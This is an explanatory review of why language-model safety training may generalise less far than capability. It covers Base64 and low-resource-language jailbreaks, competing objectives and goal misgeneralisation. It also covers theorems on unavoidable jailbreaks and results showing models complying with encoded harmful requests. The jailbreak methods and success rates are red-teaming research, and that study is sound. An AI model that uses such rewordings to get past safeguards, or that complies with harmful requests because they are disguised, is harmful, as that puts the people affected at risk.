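# Rare inputs and the limits of safety training in language models

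## Safety training, rare inputs and the suspected gap

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime, and the training mostly works when the requests are in ordinary wording. But people can also give a model text in a language with few speakers, text in code, very long documents, or a task that involves using a web browser and a folder of files. Models can handle much of this, but the way developers make them gives reason to doubt that they refuse as reliably on these inputs as on ordinary ones.

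### From raw text to refusals

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they feed it an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, and repeatedly adjust its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) so that it assigns a slightly higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the technology and its risks, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. The model learns grammar, chemistry and French without a planned curriculum, because each helps it predict the next token. Anthropic compares the result to a sophisticated autocomplete. Given a question, it may well continue with another question, as an exam paper would.

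Instruction tuning teaches a pretrained language model to answer requests. Developers collect requests paired with good replies and continue training the model on those pairs. This procedure is usually called supervised fine-tuning.

Safety training uses the same tools for a narrower purpose, to teach the model to refuse harmful requests and act within set limits. Part of it uses demonstrations that pair harmful requests with refusals. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, human reviewers rate them on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so AI feedback often replaces them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model first learns to criticise and revise its own replies using a written set of principles. In the reinforcement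 learning that follows, an AI model applies the same principles to pick the more harmless reply, without any human data on harmlessness.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on safety training in many languages, describes one way to create a training example. The model answers each harmful prompt three times, and a second model judges the answers. If the judge finds both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the two form a pair, and training shifts probability from the unsafe answer to the refusal. This is preference tuning, a simpler relative of reinforcement learning that works directly on pairs of better and worse replies.

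Outsiders mostly cannot tell how much of the training of the leading commercial models concerns safety, because the developers disclose little about it. The Allen Institute for AI, however, released the data for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists about 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text for the smaller of the two models. Supervised fine-tuning of its reasoning version used some 2.27 million prompts, of which about 89,600, or 4%, came from safety collections. In preference tuning, the share was about 11,900 of 200,000, or 6%. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate category for safety. Prompts and tokens are different units, but even if each of the 89,600 safety examples in fine-tuning were 30,000 tokens long, together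 they would amount to less than a two-thousandth of the pretraining text.

Variety matters more here than size, and pretraining and safety training get it in different ways. A web crawl for pretraining picks up chess notation, Welsh song lyrics and the source code of old web pages, whether or not anyone thought of them. A safety example exists only because a person, or a model following a person's instructions, came up with that sort of request and could tell a good reply from a bad one. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say in *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of safety training at Anthropic, that developers cannot list and train on every situation in which a model might misbehave. Anthropic now has Claude produce many kinds of synthetic data, which makes examples easier to produce but adds variety only as far as the instructions for generating them are varied.

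Thin coverage in the training data does not by itself prove a failure, because training can affect behaviour well beyond its examples. For instance, the larger Olmo 3 model's score on a set of safety tests rose from 65.3 after preference tuning to 83.6 after a long run of reinforcement learning, a stage that had no separate safety category. Some of the general chat prompts may have touched on harmful subjects, though, so the gain may not be purely a side effect of training on other topics.

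### The long tail

Most requests to a chatbot resemble many others. The rest make up the long tail, the many kinds of input that are each rare in training or use but together are numerous. Researchers call an input out of distribution when it is unlike the examples used in a given stage of training, so the same input can be in distribution for pretraining but out of distribution for safety training. An input can be rare in its form, language, setting or wording.

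Form is the easiest to see. An encoding is a reversible rewriting of text that keeps the meaning and changes the form, and a common one is Base64. It turns the harmless sentence "Many hands make light work." into

`TWFueSBoYW5kcyBtYWtlIGxpZ2h0IHdvcmsu`

Base64 encodes text three characters at a time. A computer stores each of the letters M, a and n as eight binary digits. Base64 joins these 24 digits, splits them into four groups of six, and looks up each group in a table of 64 printable characters, which gives T, W, F and u. Every three characters thus become four, so the text grows by about a third. The encoding uses no key, so anyone with the table can reverse it. Engineers devised such schemes to send files through channels that carry only text, and Base64 is common on the web, mostly for embedding images in pages and attachments in e-mail. Pretraining data therefore contains plenty of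 it. Safety datasets, however, are unlikely to include harmful requests written in Base64 unless they were designed to cover this case.

An input can also be rare because of its language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 144 safety datasets, which found that 113 of them (78.5%) were exclusively in English. A low-resource language has little text in training data but may have millions of speakers, who are not disguising anything or doing anything unusual when they write in it.

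An input can be rare because of its setting, even when every sentence is plain English. Kutasov and colleagues report that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, its leading model family in 2025, nearly all of the training environments for harmlessness were conversations with a user in which the model had no tools to call. They hypothesise that where safety training covers too little, the model tends to fall back on its pretraining prior, the behaviour it would show from pretraining alone. Agentic settings, in which the model acts through tools over several steps, are one such gap in coverage, and very long inputs may be another. Olmo 3 learned to handle long inputs in a separate training stage, which used 50 billion tokens of text for the smaller model and came before any safety examples.

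Wording, the last of the four, is the hardest to pin down. A request can be written in verse or in roundabout synonyms, placed among a dozen unrelated questions, or paired with a demand that the answer take the form of a data file. Small differences like these can matter a great deal, at least in principle. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes models deliberately built so that their training would generalise badly. Two sets of questions were identical except for a string of characters in front, and reinforcement learning on either set drove performance on the other down to zero. The paper presents these models as existence proofs and acknowledges that natural failures may look quite different. They show that success on the training examples does not guarantee success on the same task when it is presented differently.

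Real inputs are often rare in several ways at once. A web page in Yoruba that an AI agent opens halfway through a task is rare in both language and setting.

### Two explanations for one failure

A jailbreak is a rewording of a forbidden request that gets a model to answer it. People had been trading jailbreaks online for months, and developers had been patching them one at a time, when *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tried to explain why they work. The paper proposed that most jailbreaks exploit one of two weaknesses, and that both result from how developers train models.

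One way safety training can fail is through competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, for following instructions and for being safe, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. For example, if a user dictates a cheerful opening for the reply, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation once the model has written that opening. The model may be able to recognise the request as harmful and still comply, because training also rewarded the other objectives.

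The other is mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend to a kind of input but its safety training does not. Base64 is the paper's main example. Large models learn to read it in pretraining and can follow instructions written in it. Safety training probably includes no Base64, so the model has not learned to refuse requests written in it and responds as it would to any other instruction. On this account, the model can fail without anything outweighing its safety training.

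More varied safety examples should help with mismatched generalisation but do much less about competing objectives, which arise from what training rewards. Wei and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning objective behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, penalised drift from the pretrained model and rewarded predicting pretraining text, so there was a trade-off between safety and plausible continuation from the start. A single prompt can also involve both weaknesses, in which case it is impossible to tell from the outcome alone which one caused it.

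Both explanations were hypotheses in 2023, and the paper presents them that way. The researchers built new jailbreaks on each principle, and many succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. But the researchers could not inspect either model's training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. The idea that the safety data contained no Base64 was a guess, though a reasonable one.

They also argued that scale would not solve the problem. A bigger model with more pretraining can do more things, and each new ability makes possible a new kind of input that safety training may have missed. For example, GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, but a successor might. They said the problem gets worse with scale if safety training does not broaden as well. Only experiments can settle whether it has to be broadened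 case by case or whether a more capable model also generalises its refusals further.

They concluded from this that models need "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64 will miss a harmful request written in it, however well it handles English. But parity is too strong a demand to apply in every case. A few lines of ordinary code decode Base64 perfectly, and a filter could also block whatever it cannot read, though this would turn away harmless users. The demand is more convincing for poetry, allusion or a language the filter handles badly, because no simple program can recover the meaning and only something with comparable understanding could judge the request.

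### Unreadable, refused, answered

A model given a harmful request in an unusual form may fail to understand it and give a confused or irrelevant reply, understand it and refuse, or understand it and comply. Only compliance shows the suspected gap, and only if the model would have refused the same request in plain words.

A model that cannot understand a message gives no harmful answer, so a careless count will record its failure to understand as a success for safety. That protection lasts only until a newer model can understand the message. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, mostly could not make sense of Base64 requests that GPT-4 could follow. To avoid counting incomprehension as safety, Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear replies. The unclear group included both incomprehension and replies that missed the point, such as instructions for a bath bomb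 in answer to a question about a bomb.

Refusals also need careful interpretation, because a model that declined every message in Base64 would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful ones without having judged a single request. Researchers can check whether a model has read the text by measuring its decoding ability, the share of encoded texts it correctly restates in plain language. They can check whether it is responding to the harm by encoding harmless requests in the same way and seeing whether it refuses those less often, a difference known as the harm gap. Compliance can be hard to interpret too. A model may agree to help but produce nonsense because it has half understood the request, in which case it has failed to refuse but the user has gained little. The labels in *Jailbroken* record whether a reply is on topic but do not grade its accuracy.

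### What an average conceals

Developers often summarise the safety of a model in one figure, the share of harmful requests on which it fails to refuse. Such a figure can be accurate and still say almost nothing about the tail. Take an invented case. A model fails on 0.4% of common harmful requests. One rare class, say requests in a particular encoding, makes up 0.01% of all harmful requests, and on these the model fails 56% of the time. The overall failure rate is then

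0.9999 × 0.4% + 0.0001 × 56% ≈ 0.406%.

Without the weakness, the overall failure rate would have been 0.400%. In a million harmful requests, the rare class accounts for 100 requests and 56 failures, alongside roughly 4,000 ordinary failures. The total would vary by about 60 between samples of that size by chance, so even a test of a million requests could not reliably detect the weakness from the total. A random test of 10,000 requests would contain one from the rare class on average, and more than a third of such tests would contain none.

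Fifty-six failures in a million may not be worth much worry for a single class that users reach only by accident. But the tail consists of many classes, and a hundred of them, equally rare and equally weak, would make up 1% of harmful requests and more than double the overall failure rate, to about 0.96%. People who want a forbidden answer also do not choose the form of their request at random. Anyone who discovers the weak class can get a 56% failure rate by sending every request in it.

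## Theory: why safety might generalise less far than capability

The example of an invented class of requests with a 56% failure rate assumed, without explaining why, that a model could refuse reliably in ordinary wording but fail on unusual requests where its abilities still work. Theorists have offered several explanations, some with proofs, that rest on different premises and predict different patterns of failure. Some writers expect the opposite, that a model's grasp of right and wrong will generalise further than its skills.

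### Coverage

The mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues proposed rests on an argument about coverage. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Safety examples cover only a small part of the range of inputs a model can handle.
2. Many different rules fit those examples equally well and disagree about other inputs.
3. Nothing else in training picks out the rule the developers wanted.
4. So the model's refusals outside the covered range are a matter of luck, while its abilities, which pretraining exercised there, hold up.

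A model could learn the rule "refuse harmful requests" or the rule "refuse harmful requests written in ordinary prose". If every safety example is in ordinary prose, both rules produce the same behaviour on all of them, and a million more such examples would not help to distinguish between the two.

That follows logically for any finite set of examples, but the claim that nothing else picks out the rule is doubtful. Neural networks have inductive biases, which favour some of the rules that fit over others, often the simpler ones. If pretraining has already given a model an internal notion of harm that works the same way for prose, Base64 and Yoruba, then the rule without the extra clause is simpler, and training may well produce it. If the model detects harm separately in each form, a bias towards simplicity does not help in this way. Wei and colleagues knew of claims that safety training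 carries over between languages, but they took their success with Base64 as a reason for caution about how far it does.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clean example from a video game. The researchers trained a network to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns ten points for touching a coin. In training the coin always lay at the far right. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the character still ran skilfully to the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin. The network had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin on every training level.

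They called this goal misgeneralisation and distinguished it from a failure of capability, in which the character dies or gets stuck. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, defines it as a case where the agent acts as if to maximise some other reward R′ in both the old and the new environments, but this coincides with maximising the true reward R only in the old ones. Langosco and colleagues gave two necessary conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They noted that almost every realistic task meets both conditions, but that these are not sufficient, because a network may still learn the intended goal. In one maze, they trained the agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data favoured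 neither colour nor shape, so the preference must have come from the network's own inductive biases.

The amount of extra variety needed to fix the problem differs between tasks. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another maze, where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A small number of unusual safety examples could therefore be plenty or far too few, and a developer cannot tell which from the coverage argument alone.

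*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines goal misgeneralisation for any learning system, which helps extend the idea from agents running through mazes to chatbots refusing requests. The model must be capable of the intended behaviour in the new setting, must fail to show it, and must act in a way that is consistent with some other goal. The first condition excludes a chatbot that cannot read Base64. A chatbot that can read it, and that refuses a request in English but obeys the same request in Base64, plausibly meets all three conditions, with "follow instructions" as the other goal.

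Another version of the argument relies only on the amount of data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) treats a language model as a device for compressing its training data. It contains a theorem that a disturbance, such as further training, changes how well the model compresses each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size, so compression worsens far more for a small safety set than for a vast pretraining corpus. This is a reason to think refusals are fragile under later training, but it does not bear directly on whether an undisturbed model refuses requests written in Base64. In practice, safety data can apparently remain effective despite the imbalance. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes teaching safety between pretraining and instruction tuning, in a form that connects it with general reasoning. After later fine-tuning on general data, the resulting Qwen3 models still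 gave in to attacks less often than every baseline.

### Conditional policies

The coverage argument assumes that safety training gives the model a new rule, though perhaps a narrow one. Training might do less than that and merely select among behaviours the model already has:

1. Before safety training, a model contains several patterns of behaviour, or policies, each of which acts differently in different contexts.
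2. Training raises the weight of the policies that score best in the training contexts and leaves the policies themselves unchanged.
3. Some policies that score well in training behave badly elsewhere.
4. So training can perfect the model's behaviour in familiar contexts without improving it elsewhere, and can even make it worse there.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* turns this into mathematics. Write x for a prompt and y for a reply. The model is a weighted mixture,

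π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x) + … + w_N π_N(y|x),

in which the weights add up to 1 and reinforcement learning can change nothing else. Each weight is proportional to the exponential of an adjustable number ηᵢ, and following the gradient of the expected reward changes that number at the rate

wᵢ × (average reward of policy i − average reward of the whole mixture).

The weight on every policy that earns less than the best one therefore shrinks towards zero. Among policies that tie for best, those that started with more weight pull further ahead.

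The result about ties matters most for refusals. Suppose a model has both "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in ordinary prose" as policies, and all the training requests are in ordinary prose. The two policies tie on reward, so whichever had more weight after pretraining will dominate. That could be either one. If it is the broader policy, safety training on prose will also make the model refuse harmful requests in Base64.

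In the earlier example of two identical sets of questions, training generalised badly. The researchers first fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 with a billion parameters, on 1,500 transcripts of two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions tagged "A" and refuses those tagged "B", while Bob does the reverse. Afterwards the model replied as each about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on 480 questions, all tagged "A". The model came to behave like Alice, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on "A" and fell from 40% to zero on "B". The original Gemma scored 65%, so the model had kept most of its skill but no longer used it on questions tagged "B".

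A variant used years as tags. It had three policies, each of which answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. Training on questions marked 2025 restored accuracy for 2025, and training on 2026 questions did the same for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. A developer in this position would fix each failure as it appeared, but those fixes would not help prevent the next one.

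Because the researchers built in the policies themselves, the premises may still fail in an ordinary model, where policies would share most of their machinery and training one might well alter the rest. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) is closer to a natural case. It studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. The paper tests three common remedies: diluting the bad data with harmless data, fine-tuning afterwards on good behaviour, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts so that the bad behaviour becomes tied to that instruction. With each remedy, models could look well behaved on standard tests and still misbehave when the context resembled the original bad data or, for inoculation, the added instruction. Nobody wrote these conditional policies by hand, but the bad behaviour came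 from deliberately bad training data, which developers do not usually use for commercial chatbots.

An older impossibility result also treats a model as a mixture. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its framework, that if a model has any nonzero probability of some behaviour, there are prompts that trigger it, and longer prompts can do so more reliably. Each sentence of a prompt can act as evidence about which component the text comes from. Suppose a malicious component has a weight of 0.001, and each sentence is twice as likely to come from that component as from the rest of the mixture. Ten such sentences multiply the odds by 1,024, from about a thousandth to roughly even. Alignment that makes a behaviour rare without removing it therefore leaves prompts that trigger it, which a patient attacker could find.

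### Unsafe answers that remain possible

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) study the same problem using statistical learning theory. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. Their main assumption is that the concept alone determines which replies are possible, while the query affects only how probable each one is. In this framework, disguising a request changes the query but not the concept.

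They begin with pretraining and a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on fresh data than on its training sample. For prompts with harmful concepts, drawn from the same source as the training text, the bound is

expected error ≤ (training error + ϱ) / α, where ϱ = √[(KL + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

Error is the distance, between 0 and 1, from the model's distribution of replies to the true one. KL measures how far training moved the model from its starting point, n is the number of training prompts, and α is the share of prompts whose concept is harmful. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. It implies that a model that has learned its training text well will reproduce the harmful parts too, but it weakens as harmful text gets rarer. If training error and ϱ add up to 0.02, the expected error is at most 0.2 when α is 0.1. When α is 0.01, the bound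 rises to 2, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 1.

Su and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that a model can still produce harmful replies after alignment, and they base this on how models are trained. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises reward minus a penalty, which is β times the divergence from the model before this stage. The best solution to that problem multiplies the old probability of each reply by exp(reward/β) and rescales. If β is 1 and a refusal scores ten points more than a harmful reply, the odds of the harmful reply against the refusal shrink by a factor of about 22,000, but they never reach zero. The assumption requires little, because a language model gives practically every string of text some small probability anyway.

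The theorem on jailbreaks then needs an attacker who can reword the query so as to shift the model's probabilities by a distance ε. Such an attacker succeeds with probability at least

1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(N − 1))),

where N is the number of possible replies, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a grows with the share of harmful replies among the N, and γ measures how densely alignment has packed the model into the part of the safe zone beyond the attacker's reach. With N − 1 = 10,000, a = 0 and ε = 0.03, the bracket is 0.00135. If γ is 10, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least 98.7%. If alignment has been thorough enough to raise γ to 1,000, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing.

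Although the paper titles this theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", the result depends on the assumptions that alignment was less than thorough and that the attacker is powerful enough. It also concerns someone who searches for a weak spot, so it has little bearing on people who simply write in Yoruba.

Based on this diagnosis, Su and colleagues changed the penalty so that, on harmful prompts, it held the model close to its answers to a safely reworded version of the prompt. Averaged over direct requests and ten kinds of attack, the success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. This modestly supports the idea that the original penalty preserves something harmful.

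*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, discusses such limit theorems alongside a more mechanical idea called shallow safety alignment. On this account, alignment mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which is enough to start a refusal but leaves the model's harmful knowledge intact.

### Complexity

All of these arguments blame a shortage in the safety data or a leftover from pretraining. There may be a further difficulty, one that would remain if a model had learned to behave safely on every training task without a single mistake:

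1. Behaviour is harder to extend to new tasks the more sharply the right behaviour changes from one task to the next.
2. The right behaviour changes more sharply when it must also be safe.
3. So a model that learns from the same set of tasks will extend safe behaviour less far than plain competence.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, measure sharpness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that produced it:

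Lip(f) = sup ‖f(V₁) − f(V₂)‖ / ‖V₁ − V₂‖, over all pairs V₁ ≠ V₂.

The Lipschitz constant of a curve on a graph is its steepest slope. Suppose you know a function's value at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, and it is zero at every one of these points. If its Lipschitz constant is 1, it can rise no higher than 0.1 at the midpoint between two samples. If the constant is 50, it can reach 5 there and still be zero at every sample. To know the steeper function's value to within 0.1 everywhere, you would need samples 0.004 apart, which is fifty times as many. With two inputs you would need 2,500 times as many, and with three, 125,000 times as many.

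The theorem concerns linear-quadratic control, a standard problem in engineering. A machine has a state x, a list of numbers, and a controller chooses an action u at each step. The next state is Ax + Bu + Dw, where A, B and D are fixed matrices and w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The task is a matrix Q that fixes how heavily each deviation of the state counts against the controller, and another matrix, R, sets the cost of acting. For each task the best ordinary controller multiplies the state by a matrix K_unsafe(Q). A safe controller has to do as well as possible against the worst disturbance of a given total size, and it uses a different matrix, K_safe(Q). Slutzky and colleagues prove that

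Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe).

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix A can stretch a vector. The proof has three conditions. First, ‖A‖ must lie below a threshold, so that the machine settles quickly when left alone. Second, A, B and D must be symmetric and commute with one another and with R, which lets the problem split into separate one-dimensional problems. Third, at least one of the one-dimensional problems that attain α must have nonzero entries in A and D. The number α, which lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the α in the PAC-Bayesian bound, measures how close a single one-dimensional problem comes to combining the slowest settling, the strongest response to control and the smallest penalty on action.

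The fraction in front can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be less than one. In one dimension with B = R = 1, α is 1, the fraction is 1/(6‖A‖), and the threshold for ‖A‖ is about 0.26. If ‖A‖ is 0.01, the safe map is at least 17 times as steep as the ordinary one. If ‖A‖ is 0.2, the fraction is 0.83, so the theorem does not guarantee that the safe map is steeper. The large ratios arise partly because the ordinary problem becomes easy when ‖A‖ is small. With ‖A‖ at 0.01, another result in the paper implies that the Lipschitz constant of the ordinary map is no more than 0.06, so the ordinary controller hardly depends on the task. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that the fraction can drop below one, and report that the safe map was consistently steeper in simulation, including where the conditions failed.

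The theorem applies to language models only by analogy. The Lipschitz constant is undefined without a measure of distance between inputs, and there is no agreed measure for requests in English. Even in the control problem, the constant is only a proxy for the difficulty of generalising. Safety in the theorem means completing the task despite disturbances. An agent that must fill in a customer's record without being fooled by a forged e-mail faces a similar problem, and Slutzky and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained a small language-model agent on such tasks.

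By contrast, a chatbot that only has to refuse can use nearly the same sentence whatever the request, so the safe reply may be much simpler than the helpful one. The harder part is then deciding when to refuse. If the complexity argument carries over at all, it should apply better to agentic settings than to Base64-encoded requests.

### Which reaches further

These arguments are related to an older and broader dispute. In 2022 Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicted that a sufficiently general AI system's capabilities would generalise far beyond its training, but its alignment would not. He argued that very different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. He compared good capabilities to a well into which systems slide from many directions. In his view, this does not determine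 a system's goals, and nothing pulls those goals towards what people want with comparable force. His main analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced humans who used their intelligence both to reach the moon and to invent condoms, which prevent pregnancy.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a later essay written at Goodfire AI, proposes a mechanism for this. Suppose flawed data have taught a model that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with a 2. When the model later gets a wrong answer, the code that depends on it fails, and the model can track down the mistake. Now suppose flawed data have taught it to be nice and also to make people dependent on it. No failing code exposes that flaw, and if the model reconsiders its desires, it judges them by the desires it already has. Contrary to the coverage argument,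 the essay denies that overfitting to the training examples is the main obstacle. More varied examples would not help much if graders reward the wrong thing in all of them.

Greater capability can make a flawed objective more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a planner with one component that predicts the world and another that scores outcomes. Better prediction reduces mistakes, but it also makes the planner more effective at pursuing the wrong outcomes if the scoring is biased.

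Beren Millidge argued for the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). His case has roughly this shape:

1. Judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about.
2. Pretraining teaches models to judge almost for free, because people write about their values all the time.
3. What is simpler and has ample data behind it generalises further.
4. So values should generalise further than abilities.

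He gives several arguments for this. The reward model in reinforcement learning, which scores replies, is often just a small addition to a large language model, and it works well without much training. Checking a proof is easier than finding one. People are far better at criticising than at performing, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. When a cautious system is unsure whether something is good, it can also assume the worst and usually come to no harm, an option that a capable system lacks.

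This seriously weakens the coverage argument. If a model has already learned the concept of harm from trillions of tokens, safety training only has to connect that concept to refusing, and a few tens of thousands of examples might be enough. The small size of reward models is consistent with this, since a small component can do well only if the large model underneath has already learned most of what the task requires.

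Some of the other supporting arguments are weaker. Children know what they want, whereas a chatbot has to generalise what its developers want. It also must decode a request in cipher before judging it, so on encoded text its judgement can generalise at most as far as its ability. A chatbot that assumes the worst and refuses whatever looks unfamiliar would be safe in Yoruba but useless to people who speak it, and training for helpfulness discourages such refusals.

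The larger difficulty is that Millidge and Soares use "alignment" to mean different things. Millidge's arguments are mostly about whether a system can tell good from bad, while Soares is talking about what it will do. He expects capable systems to get better at answering moral questions without becoming any safer. Both could be right, since a model might recognise a Base64 request as harmful whenever it is asked to classify the text, but otherwise carry the request out. Millidge partly concedes this, writing that he does not fully understand how training instils values in an agent, and that a reward model may have weak points that a system optimised against it would find.

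### Observations that would separate the views

The accounts predict different results when developers add a few examples of a rare input, such as harmful requests in one cipher. If the problem is coverage and the network tends towards the broad rule, the examples may repair that cipher and similar ones, much as 2% of levels did in CoinRun. If the model is a mixture of conditional policies, the examples may repair only that cipher, just as each repair was limited to one year. The complexity argument predicts a gap between ability and safety on new tasks, even when both were learned from the same earlier tasks.

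They also disagree about what happens as models become more capable. On Millidge's view, once a model can read a cipher well, its harm gap there should approach the gap in plain English without new safety examples, provided that its judgement governs its replies. Wei and colleagues expected each new ability to create a new vulnerability unless safety training expanded to cover it. Soares's view is harder to test, because he expects trouble only past some threshold of generality and says in advance that improving scores on alignment tests before then will not reassure him. He concedes that this is inconvenient, since people have already seen most of the early warning evidence he expects.

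A fair comparison of how far safety and capability generalise would train a model on an ability and a safe behaviour, using equally many and equally varied examples of each, then test both on inputs increasingly unlike those examples. If a model learns an ability from trillions of tokens but refusals from only thousands of examples, and the refusals generalise less far, the cause could be either the narrower range of training examples or a difficulty specific to safety.

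OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) provides part of such a comparison. The researchers took a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems facing a choice behave well. A second copy read similar documents in which they behave badly, and a third read neither. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training, and ended with similar abilities. On multiple-choice questions like those behind the documents, the first copy did best and the second did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook, which were slightly less like the documents. In chat, there was no consistent difference between the first two copies, and both did at least as well as the third. In agentic tests, the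 averages of all three were statistically indistinguishable.

The effect faded with distance, while general ability stayed level. But that ability came from ordinary pretraining and long training on reasoning problems, while the documents were fiction and invented articles about AI, with no practice in refusing anything. To find out whether safety in particular fades, OpenAI would need to teach another copy of the model a new skill using 340 million tokens of equally artificial text, then test that skill at the same distances.

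## Experiments with encoded and disguised text

OpenAI's test of its documents relied on a rough judgement about which questions were further from them. Encodings allow a more controlled experiment. Researchers encode a harmful request, send the original and encoded versions to a model, and compare how often it refuses each. An encoding is reversible, so both versions contain the same request, and a difference in refusals must be related to the form. The exact cause is harder to identify, because the model may not have been able to read the text, and a change of form often brings other changes, such as an added instruction to decode.

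### Asking the same thing twice

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) define this design in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. They link every input in one set to exactly one input in another, and require linked inputs to have the same meaning and be equally harmful. A system is safe with respect to the link if a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to its partner. The link could be a translation, a cipher, a change from text to pictures, or splitting one message into several.

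There is no standard measure of how close two texts are in meaning, so Broomfield and colleagues accept as evidence either a clearly specified transformation that can reasonably be expected to preserve meaning or a high similarity between the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent them. Encodings easily qualify as clearly specified transformations. Rewording is more doubtful, since a vaguer version of a harmful request may be less harmful.

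The definition concerns pairs, and averages can hide differences within a pair. Broomfield and colleagues built 4,136 harmful instructions into attacks on eight models from the GPT, Claude 3 and Llama 3 families, and sent each attack both as a single message and split over several. Averaged over the models, 21.0% succeeded as single messages and 24.1% when split. But of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% only as a single message. A model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes answer the same message differently on a second try, but chance alone should not favour either form. The standard errors for Opus were three to seven percentage points, so the sample was probably fairly small. The attacks also contained sentences meant to prime a compliant answer, so they tested competing objectives as well as unfamiliar form.

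### Base64 in 2023

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Jailbroken*. Wei and colleagues used 32 harmful requests, taking half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and adapting the rest from Anthropic's red-teaming data, a record of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Developers had used examples like these to guide safety training, so an unfamiliar subject would be an unlikely explanation for a failure. The researchers sent the requests to three models in plain text and in more than two dozen altered forms. They labelled the replies by hand because many were also encoded, often with errors.

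In plain text, GPT-4 complied with one of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 with none. In the main Base64 condition, which encoded the request and asked for an encoded reply, GPT-4 complied with 11 (34%) and Claude with 12 (38%). The table gives the percentages of replies that complied, refused or were unclear, in that order, for this condition and for several reduced versions of it.

| Condition | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
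|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3 / 97 / 0 | 3 / 94 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 3 / 6 / 91 | 34 / 66 / 0 | 38 / 56 / 6 |
| Only the request in Base64 | 0 / 53 / 47 | 9 / 88 / 3 | 0 / 97 / 3 |
| Only the reply in Base64 | 0 / 9 / 91 | 6 / 94 / 0 | 3 / 94 / 3 |
| Encoded request with no other text | 0 / 0 / 100 | 16 / 81 / 3 | 3 / 94 / 3 |

The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for 11 successes out of 32 runs from about 20% to 52%. Wei and colleagues also generated a larger set of 317 requests with GPT-4, which they did not look at until they had collected the data. They kept only requests that both GPT-4 and Claude declined in plain text, so the baseline was zero by construction. They ran only their three strongest attacks on this set. Two of these combined several methods, and the two models complied with between 86% and 93% of requests under them. Base64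 alone was not one of the three attacks, so its rates come only from the 32 requests.

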